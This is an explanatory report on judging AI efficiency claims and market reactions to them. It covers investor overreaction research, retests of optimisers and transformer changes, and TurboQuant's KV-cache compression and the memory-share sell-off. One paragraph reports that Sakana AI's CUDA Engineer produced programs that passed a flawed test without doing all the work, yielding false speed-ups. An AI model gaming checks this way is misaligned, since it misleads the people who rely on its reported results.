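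The researchers applied this test to some 20 years of options on the S&P 500, whose prices imply probabilities for where the index will stand on a given date. Months before that date, the implied probabilities moved back and forth a lot, but very little uncertainty went away. In the last two weeks, this pattern disappeared or reversed. More than 5 million trades on sports events showed the same thing. Option prices are an imperfect measure of belief because they also reflect investors' dislike of risk, but surveys of forecasters show a similar pattern. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that the survey literature finds more overreaction at longer horizons. In January 2025, demand for AI chips in 2030 was still years away, so overreaction is the more likely mistake if the pattern carries over.

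### Outcomes that suddenly look likely

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's model of *diagnostic expectations* puts overreaction at the centre of how people form expectations, with beliefs too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad ones. Equitable Growth's *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* quotes the idea that people put too much weight on outcomes that incoming data have made more likely. In this model, if the probability of a low-demand future rises from 10% to 18%, investors give that future too much weight because its probability has nearly doubled, even though it is still improbable.

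With only two possible futures, the model raises the likelihood ratio to the power 1 + θ, where θ is the strength of the bias and is zero if there is none. If θ is 1, a value chosen for illustration and not an estimate, a true ratio of 2.3 has the same effect as a ratio of 5.2 would without bias. Fairly modest news would then account for all of Nvidia's fall.

*Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) revisits an older finding that shares with the most optimistic forecasts of long-term earnings growth later return less than those with the most pessimistic forecasts, and attributes it to analysts overreacting to news about earnings. An average of many forecasts may not show the same bias. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that individual forecasters of macroeconomic and financial variables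 typically overreact to news, while the consensus underreacts. A dramatic change of mind by one analyst is therefore a poor guide to where the consensus should move.

The theory of diagnostic expectations conflicts with the card experiment, because it predicts that people exaggerate strong evidence as well as weak, whereas the card players underreacted to strong evidence. *Extreme Categories and Overreaction to News* (Kwon and Tang, 2024) offers a partial explanation, that the bias depends on the kind of news. Investors judge a product launch by the launches they remember, such as the iPhone's. They should therefore overreact more to kinds of news that have included a few enormous successes or failures.

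Kwon and Tang tested this on 24 categories of American corporate news from 2011 to 2018, by checking whether the first day's share-price move continued or reversed over the next 90 days. In the categories with the most extreme outcomes, such as mergers and lawsuits, prices reversed by up to 23% of the first day's move. In the least extreme categories, such as earnings announcements, they moved up to 7% further in the same direction. A claimed AI breakthrough seems much closer to the extreme categories, although the study covers news about a company's own affairs, and DeepSeek's release moved the shares of other companies. Even a 23% reversal would shrink a 17% fall by only about 4 percentage points, to about 13%.

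### Old results and new audiences

On a Sunday in May 1998, the *New York Times* ran an article about two drugs from EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, that had made large tumours in mice shrink and disappear. EntreMed's shares rose from $12 on the Friday before the article to a high of $85 on the Monday after it, and closed that day at $51.81. The company's finance chief told the *Los Angeles Times* that the article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new scientific findings (*EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*).

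The journal *Nature* had published results for one of the drugs the previous November, and newspapers, including the *Times* itself, had covered them. EntreMed's shares rose 28% in a day on that news, to $15.25, but had lost the gain by the Friday before the Sunday article. The article, which retold the results five months later, added about $40 to the share price in a day, compared with about $3 for the scientific paper. Over the next three weeks, the shares stayed above $30, and other biotechnology shares rose too.

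At least one of those reactions has to be wrong, though the prices can't show which. Investors may have paid too little attention in November or overreacted in May. Either way, the timing of the move depended on when people noticed the research, not on when it appeared.

Stale news has a smaller effect on most shares than it had on EntreMed's. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured how closely each news story about a company resembled the previous ten. Share prices responded less to stories that repeated old ones, as they should. But price moves on days of stale news tended to reverse over the following week, so even the smaller response was partly an overreaction. Individual investors traded more aggressively on stale stories, and the reversals were larger in shares they traded heavily.

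Whole indices can also react to old news. Official unemployment figures are free to everyone on the day they come out, yet Birz (2017), in *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market*, found that newspaper stories about old figures were related to the S&P 500's return the following week. The effect disappeared completely the week after. Articles that combine facts from several older stories seem to move prices more than reprints do, and those moves are more likely to reverse.

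Many articles of that last kind appeared in January 2025, when reporters combined R1's test scores with a cost figure for V3 that was already a month old. The delay was longer for TurboQuant, Google's method of compressing the KV cache. Its paper had been public for months before memory-chip shares fell.

The resemblance to EntreMed is limited, because there was real news in the weeks between V3 and the crash. DeepSeek released R1, and its app became popular. This gave investors some new reason to care about the cost figure, even though the figure itself was old by then.

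Some professional investors may have read the V3 report in December and thought chip shares were too expensive, but they still had to decide when to sell. Betting against Nvidia loses money until others agree, and nobody could know whether that would take a week, a month or a year. When the subject reached the front pages, investors learned that many other people were about to reach the same conclusion, which was a good reason to sell at once even if they had learned nothing new about AI. The date of a price fall is therefore a bad guide to the date of the technical advance, and a forecaster who treats them as the same will mistake old evidence for new.

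### Forced sales and profit-taking

Some shareholders sell in a falling market for reasons unrelated to how many chips AI needs. Suppose a fund has put $100 of its own money and $100 of borrowed money into chip shares. After a 17% fall, its $200 of shares are worth $166. It still owes $100, so its own stake is down to $66. To bring its debt back in line with its stake, it has to sell $34 of shares, about a fifth of what it has left, and repay part of the loan. It would have to do this even if its manager thought the DeepSeek story was nonsense.

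One fund being forced to sell has little effect on the price. But if many funds have made the same bet with borrowed money, which traders call a crowded position, they all have to sell at once, and each sale lowers the price and adds to the others' losses. Funds may also sell other holdings to raise cash, which spreads the fall to companies that the news hardly affects. Investors who haven't borrowed may sell too. Someone who has doubled their money, for example, may decide to take the profit at the first bad news.

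Crowding and profit-taking could help explain why Vistra and Constellation fell harder than Nvidia, since many of their owners had large gains from 2024 to protect. But shares that have risen a lot on hopes of AI growth also have prices that depend most on that growth, so the valuation formula predicts that they would fall hardest even without forced selling. Daily prices can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show who sold or why.

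However, if a share fell because its owners were forced to sell to raise cash, bargain hunters should push the price back up once the selling stops. There is no reason to expect that recovery if the share fell because the company's prospects had worsened.

### When large moves reverse and when they continue

Savor (2012), in *Stock Returns After Major Price Shocks*, applied roughly this idea to 166,470 cases from 1995 to 2009 in which an American share moved by more than 10% in a day, after adjustment for the market and other common influences. He took a buy or sell recommendation from an analyst, published within a trading day of the move, as a sign that the move reflected real information. About four-fifths of the moves had no such recommendation. He suggests several causes for these, including shifts in sentiment, private information, and liquidity shocks, in which shareholders suddenly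 need to sell.

Moves without a report tended to reverse by about 9.6% of their original size over the next 20 trading days, while those with a report tended to continue, but only if the analysts agreed with the market. When a share fell but analysts recommended buying it, the price usually recovered some of the loss. Savor interprets this as a sign that investors underreact to news about a company's prospects and overreact to everything else.

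Chan (2003), in *Stock price reaction to news and no-news*, found a similar split using news headlines. Prices kept moving in the same direction after news and reversed after moves without any, mostly among shares that had fallen. The result depends, though, on whether headlines or analysts are used to identify news. When Savor applied his own method to Chan's headline data, moves with a headline also reversed, but by less than moves without one. *Do US Stock Markets Typically Overreact to Corporate News Stories?* (2006) used a much larger set of 245,429 *Wall Street Journal* stories and found that prices reversed on average after news. Its results often changed with the choice of event window, a weakness that also affects comparisons of the R1 and Kimi K3 releases.

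A clear drift in a share price after news may mean that investors were slow to understand it, but the research described on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) attributes the drift to large institutions that understand the news and spread their trades over days to avoid being noticed. Once the research removed that effect, it found that the market overreacted to news.

Whether a price move later continues or reverses also depends on how long one waits. Savor's review of earlier work reports reversals within a month, continuation over 3 to 12 months, and reversals again over three to five years. The three-to-five-year finding comes from a well-known 1985 paper by De Bondt and Thaler. A commentator who wants to prove that a sell-off was an overreaction, or that it wasn't, can usually find a time horizon that supports the claim.

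Savor's results weakly suggest a partial recovery from Nvidia's fall in January 2025, because his data show reversals when analysts disagree with the market, and most analysts who commented on the fall thought it overdone. But reversing 9.6% of the 17% fall would recover only 1.6 percentage points, and by late March the shares had lost another 8%. Ordinary news can easily outweigh an effect that small, so Nvidia's price could neither confirm nor refute it. Savor also estimated that trading on his two patterns together would have earned close to 37% a year in abnormal returns, and a pattern that profitable tends to attract traders who weaken it.

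Analysts' forecast changes after a large price move are a more useful clue to whether it will last than their comments on the day. Govindaraj, Livnat and colleagues (2014) found in *Large Price Changes and Subsequent Returns* that large moves continued when analysts revised their price targets or earnings forecasts immediately afterwards, and reversed when they didn't. A forecaster can check for such revisions within days of an AI announcement. If chip shares have dropped 10% and no analyst has changed an earnings forecast, sentiment or forced selling is a more likely cause. If analysts have cut their forecasts, the news probably did matter for profits, and it is then worth checking whether they expect customers to buy fewer chips or only to pay less for them.

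## How often do early efficiency claims hold up?

Investors react to an efficiency claim within days, but independent tests usually take months. Until then, a forecaster can start from the *base rate*, the share of comparable past claims that held up when other researchers tested them. Several groups have retested many methods side by side, with the same data and computing budget. Most of the gains shrank, and many disappeared.

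Most of this evidence concerns new training methods that their inventors published after fairly small experiments. It is less informative about compression methods such as TurboQuant or about what a company like DeepSeek spent on training a finished model.

### Faster training methods

A model learns by adjusting its parameters slightly after each batch of text. The *optimiser* is the rule that sets the size and direction of these adjustments. For years, most developers of language models have used one called AdamW. Inventors of rival optimisers typically claim that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does. If that were true, switching would save roughly 30% to 50% of the compute in a training run.

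Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser's settings separately and varied the training text from about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, to eight times that. For each rival, they recorded the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and worked out how much text AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss. If a rival needed 10 billion tokens and AdamW 13 billion, the speed-up was 1.3.

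No rival optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the largest gains came on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best rivals were about 1.1 times as fast, which would save 9% of the training text rather than half. Even that advantage didn't show up on ten standard benchmarks, where the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and the one trained with Muon, one of the best-known rivals, averaged 66.98%. Optimisers like Muon also need up to 10% more calculation per step even when well programmed, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain when speed is measured by time.

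An earlier retest had less favourable results. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested six methods on two older language models, BERT and T5, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a single GPU. Two methods trained only part of the network at a time, two skipped training text that seemed uninformative, and two were new optimisers, Lion and Sophia. With 24 hours of training, none of the six produced a model that did better on later tasks than one trained in the ordinary way.

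One of these methods, layer stacking, did help when training time was short. It trains a shallow network first and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. After 6 hours, a T5 model trained this way scored 38.9 on a test of following instructions, against 34.2 for ordinary training. After 24 hours it still scored 38.9, while ordinary training had reached 39.5. The early gain would therefore be of little use to a company that trains its models for months.

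*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results from AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times training methods on fixed hardware. Each of the 13 entries had to use one group of settings for nine tasks ranging from translation to medical imaging. Schedule-Free AdamW, a variant of AdamW, came first, though it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. Second place went to ordinary AdamW with good settings. It was entered as a newer method, AdEMAMix, but it phased in that method's new component over 500,000 steps, and the tasks were designed to take between about 8,000 and 113,000. An entry that did use AdEMAMix came twelfth.

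### Changes to the model's design

Researchers have also proposed many changes to the transformer itself. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase at Google and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 finished training with a lower loss than the standard model, some only very slightly lower.

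Only six of the 15 did this without adding parameters or slowing down training. Five were closely related versions of one idea, a gated activation function, and the sixth was RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. To find out whether they had implemented the others badly, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. The six who replied all said it was correct. However, a higher loss does not always mean that a variant failed to do what was claimed for it. Sharing parameters between layers, for example, is mainly a way to save memory.

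Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes, testing them all at 1.2 billion parameters and some again at 3 billion. They trained the standard model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance. Six changes beat the standard model by more than this variation, seven made no clear difference and six made the model worse.

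Some of the six successes could be luck. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look helpful. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two successes remained. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Only Softpick, which alters how the model distributes its attention over earlier text, passed every check. It raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points.

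One success in 19 probably understates how many of the changes work, though. Zhao and colleagues also trained seven of the more promising changes at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them had not stood out at the smaller size. Several of the apparent failures were therefore probably real gains too small to distinguish from chance in the first test. The study also used the same settings for every change, which puts any that need different settings at a disadvantage. The inventors of two changes that failed report benefits in far larger models.

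Sometimes nobody has run a fair comparison of competing methods. *Pruning* means removing parameters from a trained network so that it takes less memory or calculation to run. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, collected 81 papers on pruning and found that about a quarter compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one. The papers used 195 different combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. Many methods did shrink networks with little loss of accuracy, but Blalock and colleagues could not say which method was best or how much the field had improved in three decades. They also found that switching to a better network design generally helped more than pruning an old one.

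### How a gain disappears

A reported twofold speed-up can disappear even when all the numbers are real. In the optimiser studies, the most common reason is a badly tuned baseline. Many papers on new optimisers took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the parameters is, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. Anyone who tuned a new optimiser carefully but left AdamW on the GPT-3 settings could therefore report a twofold gain that AdamW's users could have had by changing the learning rate.

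The inventors of Soap, another rival optimiser, did tune AdamW separately. They claimed a more modest 1.4-fold speed-up, which was closer than any other claim to what Wen and colleagues measured. Sophia's inventors claimed a twofold speed-up. They had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW works best at a much lower learning rate when the text is only partly shuffled. On properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage for models under half a billion parameters.

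A baseline can also look bad because someone measured it too early. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and much of the final improvement comes in that phase. Suppose a new method finishes training in 20 hours and ordinary training would take 24. At hour 20, the ordinary run hasn't finished lowering its learning rate, so its model looks worse than it will at the end. If its developers had planned for 20 hours from the start, it might have done just as well. Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in several of the papers whose methods they retested. Wen and colleagues point out that rankings can even reverse as the learning rate falls. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in their paper on *ArchSpace*, a public platform for testing model designs.

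Even a fair comparison on a small model may not predict the result on a large one. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their measurements that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the standard amount of text. The ranking also depended on how much text the model saw. Muon was the best optimiser with up to about four times the standard amount, but Soap and another rival, Kron, overtook it at eight times. DeepSeek's V3 has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, so neither the inventors' small experiments nor the retests show what would happen at that size.

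The choice of metric can also exaggerate a method's efficiency. Efficiency is often measured in training steps, but some methods do more work per step. The design described in *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) matched its baseline's quality in 1.93 times fewer steps, but each step took about 17% longer, so training was only 1.64 times as fast by the clock. The paper reports both figures, but a hurried reader might repeat only one.

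Loss usually tracks ability fairly well, but it can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, which replaces the standard formula for weighting each earlier token. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its average benchmark score was 16 percentage points lower.

Some reductions in parameters or computation don't make a model run faster in practice. GPUs are fast because they multiply full grids of numbers. If pruning removes half the parameters at scattered places, the grid has gaps, and the chip may take as long as before unless it has special support for them. Blalock and colleagues warn that parameter and FLOP counts are only loosely related to actual speed, memory use and power consumption. FLOP counts also leave out the time spent fetching data from memory.

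Some efficiency claims rest on faulty tests. In February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI said that its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes programs for GPUs, had made common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Users who tried the programs found that one reported speed-up was actually about three times slower than the standard version. A flaw in the test code had let some programs pass without doing all the work. Sakana acknowledged the problem within days. A hundredfold speed-up should have made people suspicious, because Nvidia's engineers had been optimising the same operation for years.

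The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a tiny model that the start-up Sapient Intelligence presented in 2025, was a less clear-cut case. With only 27 million parameters, it scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which some far larger models did worse. When ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles, tested it on hidden ones, it scored 32%, so much of the result held up. But an ordinary transformer of the same size, which ARC Prize trained in the same way, scored within about 5 points of it, so the hierarchical design had contributed little. Much more of the score came from letting the model refine its answer repeatedly, and the model had also trained on example solutions to the same puzzles it would face. An investor who concluded that tiny models could soon replace large language models would have been wrong.

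### Methods that survived

A few methods have held up well enough to become standard practice, and mixture-of-experts is the clearest example. In tests by Narang and colleagues, the two mixture-of-experts designs had the lowest final losses of the 51 variants. They needed only 5% more calculation than the standard transformer and ran about 9% slower per step. But they also needed more memory, as the larger of the two had five times as many parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates from the literature that the method cuts training compute about twofold. DeepSeek's V3 uses this design, so at least part of its low cost came from a method specialists had known about for years.

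FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, speeds up the attention step. The usual method writes a large table of intermediate results to the chip's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the much faster memory next to the processor, so it never has to write the full table to main memory. Dao and colleagues measured elapsed time and reported a 15% speed-up over the record for training BERT and a threefold speed-up for GPT-2. The output is the same apart from rounding, so there was no loss of quality to dispute, and anyone with a GPU could time it. FlashAttention doesn't reduce the FLOP count, so its benefit wouldn't show up in a study that counts only FLOP.

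In 8-bit training, developers store many of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory those numbers take up. Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips also have twice the peak speed for 8-bit calculations as for 16-bit ones. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the model. Before training V3 this way, DeepSeek ran trials on smaller models and reported that the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. The actual speed-up is less than twofold because some sensitive calculations still need higher precision.

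Muon is harder to classify. Its promoters claimed a twofold speed-up, but Wen and colleagues found at most a 1.4-fold speed-up on small models. Yet Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a predecessor of K3, with a variant of Muon, and Wang and colleagues use Muon together with AdamW in their standard recipe. In the AlgoPerf results, Muon ranked sixth on wall-clock time. It ranked first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made the targets 12% easier, so it got close to the original targets quickly but then fell short.

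The AlgoPerf results also show why users could disagree about Muon and all be right. When Kasimbeg and colleagues picked the best settings for each task separately, Muon did better than the three other optimisers in the comparison. With one group of settings for all nine tasks, it kept only 47% of that performance, while a close relative of AdamW kept 66% and narrowly overtook it. A large lab that can tune Muon for one kind of model will get more out of it than someone who wants a method that works straight away. Splitting Muon's extra calculations among the GPUs, instead of repeating them on each one, also raised its benchmark score from 0.38 to 0.42.

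Some evidence for these methods was available early on. FlashAttention came with timings on real hardware. Mixture-of-experts and 8-bit training each had an obvious drawback, higher memory use for the first and lower precision for the second, which made it easier to believe that the saving was real. Similarly, Narang and colleagues found in 2021 that most of the changes that helped were either simple or used more parameters or time. Some, less reassuringly, had the advantage of having been developed in the same codebase as the test.

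The best sign is probably that a competitor uses the method in an expensive training run, because the competitor loses money if it doesn't work. This takes months or years to become visible, so it wouldn't have helped anyone on 27 January 2025. All of these signs also come from looking back at methods that succeeded, and plenty of forgotten methods may have had published timings and an honest list of drawbacks too.

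### Why overall efficiency still rises quickly

The compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, which seems odd if most new methods disappoint. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Efficiency can rise quickly even when most ideas for improving it fail, partly because developers keep the ideas that work and drop the rest. Suppose a lab tries 100 ideas in a year, drops 88, and keeps 12 that each make training 1.1 times as fast. If the gains multiply, training becomes 1.1^12, or about 3.1, times as fast. Someone who retested all 100 ideas would still report a failure rate of 88%.

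Efficiency gains from different methods overlap in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the main improvements to language models one at a time on small models, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but using all the improvements together gave only 7.9. Two methods may fix the same weakness, leaving the second with little to improve. Multiplying several announced savings will therefore usually overestimate the total.

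Rare, large changes explain more of the total than the accumulation of small ones. The researchers extrapolated their results to the scale of leading models in 2023 and could account for a gain of 3,360-fold since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6 |

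The remaining gap to the 22,000 figure is about 6.5-fold. It might come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small improvements that nobody has measured. It could also be an error in the extrapolation, which starts from models with at most 29 million parameters.

The gains in the first two rows depend heavily on scale, so a developer with a small budget would have seen far less of this progress. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold. This also limits what we can learn from the retests. A small test would have shown that the transformer was better, but badly underestimated by how much. Other methods might look useless in a small test and still help at scale.

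*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large training runs, and infers that future improvements in algorithms may add little until someone has enough compute to use them. If so, efficiency gains and large chip orders can naturally go together.

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A claim that AI is becoming three times as efficient each year therefore needs to specify a baseline, and a company that already uses modern methods should expect smaller gains than one upgrading from a 2012 design.

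Estimates of the overall rate differ for this and other reasons. From 2012 to 2023, a 22,000-fold gain works out at 2.5-fold a year and a 3,360-fold gain at 2.1-fold. Whitfill argued in 2025 that Ho and colleagues' method fails to separate the effects of better algorithms and larger budgets, and that the correct total may be about a tenth as large, or about twofold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates roughly 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Its figure includes improvements made after the main phase of training, but one of its key inputs comes from only two families of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates more directly, by looking for models that match an earlier model's ability with less training compute. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest much faster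 improvement since early that year, although outsiders can't check them.

The choice of task matters even more. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites an estimate that the efficiency of image recognition doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a 2.8-fold gain every two years. It also cites a more than 280-fold fall between late 2022 and late 2024 in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5. The second figure is a price rather than an amount of compute, and the paper warns against comparing the two. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the study behind the first figure, repeats a warning from Grace's earlier survey that such estimates tend to be optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

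### A range for the base rate

The four studies that tested methods one by one allow a rough count.

| Study | Methods counted | Held in full | Held in part | Vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | 51 design variants | 6 | 9 | 36 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | 6 training methods | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Wen and colleagues | 5 optimisers with a published speed-up | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 design changes | 1 | 5 | 13 |

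The columns' meanings vary between rows. For the training methods and optimisers, "held in full" means a gain about as large as the inventors claimed. The two studies of design changes didn't compare their results with the size of the original claims, so there it means a gain that needed no extra resources (Narang and colleagues) or one that passed every check (Zhao and colleagues). "Held in part" covers gains that were smaller, less certain or needed extra resources, and "vanished" covers methods that made no measurable difference or made things worse. Mixture-of-experts is in the middle column because it needs more memory, although it is designed to use memory to save calculation.

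Across the rows, 0% to 12% of claims held in full, and 17% to 80% held at least in part. Adding up the rows to get a single percentage would be a mistake because Narang and colleagues' variants would dominate the total, five of their six full successes are versions of one idea, and Sophia would count twice. The retests also sometimes disagree. Semenov and colleagues ranked AdEMAMix and another optimiser, Mars, above Muon in 2025, while Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than Mars and attributed the difference in results largely to how much text each experiment processed per step.

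Which methods get retested could bias the count in either direction. Researchers retest methods that have attracted attention, which may be better than average or just better publicized. Commercial labs run the largest tests, but Wang and colleagues note that the labs rarely report publicly which ideas worked and which they abandoned. A lab may also keep its best methods secret, which leaves them out of the count. None of the four studies tested models larger than 3 billion parameters, so a method that helps only in very large models would count as a failure.

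For a new method that its inventors have tested only on small models, a reasonable starting estimate is at most about a one in eight chance that the full gain survives, and a 30% to 50% chance that some useful part of it does. The 30% comes from the two largest studies, which both found about that rate. The 50% allows for the small gains that Zhao and colleagues first missed and for the better record of optimisers, four of which kept part of their advantage. The estimated gain should also be smaller than the claimed one, since the best optimisers sped up training by 1.1 to 1.4 times rather than the claimed two times.

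This range fits finished products much less well. When a company publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, outsiders' measurements of its speed and test scores should quickly replace any base rate.

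## What did independent tests find about Google's TurboQuant?

TurboQuant is a method for compressing the KV cache, the memory where a language model stores the results of processing earlier text. When Google promoted it in March 2026, it claimed the method could shrink the cache at least sixfold with no loss of accuracy, and shares in memory-chip makers fell. Outsiders could check this claim much more easily than DeepSeek's training cost, because the method was public and a few GPUs were enough to run it. By the end of May, several groups had tested it, and most were disappointed.

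### What the cache holds

Every layer of a transformer calculates vectors (lists of numbers) called keys and values for each token. When the model generates its next token, it compares a new vector, the query, with the keys of all the earlier tokens to measure how relevant each of them is. It then averages the values, giving the relevant tokens more weight. The keys and values of old tokens don't change, so the model can keep them in the cache.

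Every new token adds the same amount of data, so a text twice as long needs twice the cache. In the example from How To Scale Your Model, the cache takes up 8 gigabytes for about 8,000 tokens, or about a megabyte per token. Ten users with texts of that length would need 80 gigabytes, which is all the memory on an H100, and that memory also has to hold the model's parameters. The chip also has to read the cache again for each new token, which takes time.

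### Rotating and rounding

Models usually store each number in the cache in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values, while three bits allow only eight. Rounding that coarsely works only if the eight values are well placed, which is difficult when a few numbers in a vector are far larger than the rest. If the eight values are spread widely enough to cover the large numbers, most of the small ones are rounded to the same value. Most older methods store extra scaling constants for each small block of data, which can add one or two bits per number, according to *TurboQuant*, Google's blog post promoting the method (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026).

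The paper behind the post, by Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, gets around this by rotating each vector at random before rounding it. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length or its angle to other vectors rotated in the same way, and attention depends only on those. But it spreads the large numbers over the whole vector. After the rotation, the numbers in any long vector follow nearly the same bell curve, whatever the text was about, so the best values to round to can be worked out once and used for everything. With 2 bits per number, a vector of length 1 and *d* numbers has these four:

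±0.453/√d and ±1.51/√d

The program records which of the four values is nearest to each number. To read the vector back, it looks up these values and undoes the rotation. Zandieh and colleagues give the average squared error, as a share of the vector's squared length, as 0.36 at 1 bit, 0.117 at 2 bits, 0.03 at 3 and 0.009 at 4, so each extra bit makes the error three to four times smaller. They also prove that no method using *b* bits can get the error below 1/4^b on the hardest vectors, and that TurboQuant's error is always within a factor of about 2.7 of this limit. A second version uses one of its bits to correct a bias that rounding introduces into the attention scores.

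The proof concerns errors in vectors. It can't predict how many more questions a model will get wrong, and that takes an experiment.

### The paper and the blog post

Zandieh and colleagues posted their paper online in April 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it the following January. Their main experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts. The model averaged 50.06 with both the full 16-bit cache and a 3.5-bit cache, and 49.44 with a 2.5-bit cache. The bit counts are fractional because some numbers in each vector get an extra bit. With the cache cut to a quarter of its normal size, the model was also as good as before at finding a sentence hidden in documents of up to 104,000 tokens.

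Zandieh and Mirrokni made bolder claims in the blog post of 24 March 2026. They wrote that TurboQuant reduced the cache "by a factor of at least 6x" on the hidden-sentence tests, and that it could compress the cache to 3 bits without losing accuracy and be up to eight times as fast.

A sixfold reduction from 16 bits leaves 2.7 bits per number. In the paper's LongBench results, the setting that didn't lower the score made the cache only 4.6 times smaller. The 2.5-bit setting made it 6.4 times smaller but lowered the score slightly, by 0.6 points. The eightfold speed-up applied only to calculating attention scores, and it compared 4-bit keys with 32-bit keys, although 16 bits is the usual format. If the time this calculation takes is proportional to the data read, the gain over 16-bit keys would be about fourfold.

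Some accounts of TurboQuant left out some of these qualifications. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley told clients that the algorithm "makes AI inference 8x faster while using 6x less memory", Schussler reported in the Bloomberg article *Google breakthrough spurs chip selloff despite analyst doubt*. The article also said the method would reduce the cost of training, but TurboQuant compresses the cache during inference and does not reduce the memory that training needs.

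### How much memory it could free

Many services already store the cache in 8 bits, so the saving for them is much smaller than the one Google advertised. The effect on total memory is smaller again, because the chip also has to hold the model's parameters. The share of memory that compression frees is

share freed = cache's share of memory × (1 − 1 ÷ compression factor)

The table assumes that the cache fills 30% of the memory before compression.

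| Change in the cache | Times smaller | Share of total memory freed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's "at least 6x" | 6 | 25% |
| 16 bits to 3 | 5.3 | 24% |
| 8 bits to 3 | 2.7 | 19% |
| 16 bits to 8 | 2 | 15% |

Many services had already moved from 16 bits to 8 before TurboQuant. That change frees more than half as much memory as Google's sixfold reduction would. The *Seoul Economic Daily* put TurboQuant's actual effect at 2.6 times in a headline on 27 March, close to the reduction a service already using 8 bits would get.

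A service that handles long texts for many users may have a cache that fills far more than 30% of its memory, and it would gain more from compressing it. Whether it could use the freed memory to serve more people at once depends on how fast the chips process a compressed cache. The blog post gave only one timing, of a single step, which was a poor guide to that speed.

### The falls in memory shares

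Memory shares fell in New York on Wednesday 25 March, the day after the blog post. Micron lost 3%, Western Digital 4.7% and SanDisk 5.7%, according to The Next Web's *Google's new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026). Quartz reported that in Asia the next day, Samsung fell nearly 5%, SK Hynix 6% and the Japanese company Kioxia almost 6%. Losses in New York were larger on the 26th. Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell* reported that Micron was down 7.2%, Seagate 8.3% and SanDisk 10.1% during trading that day.

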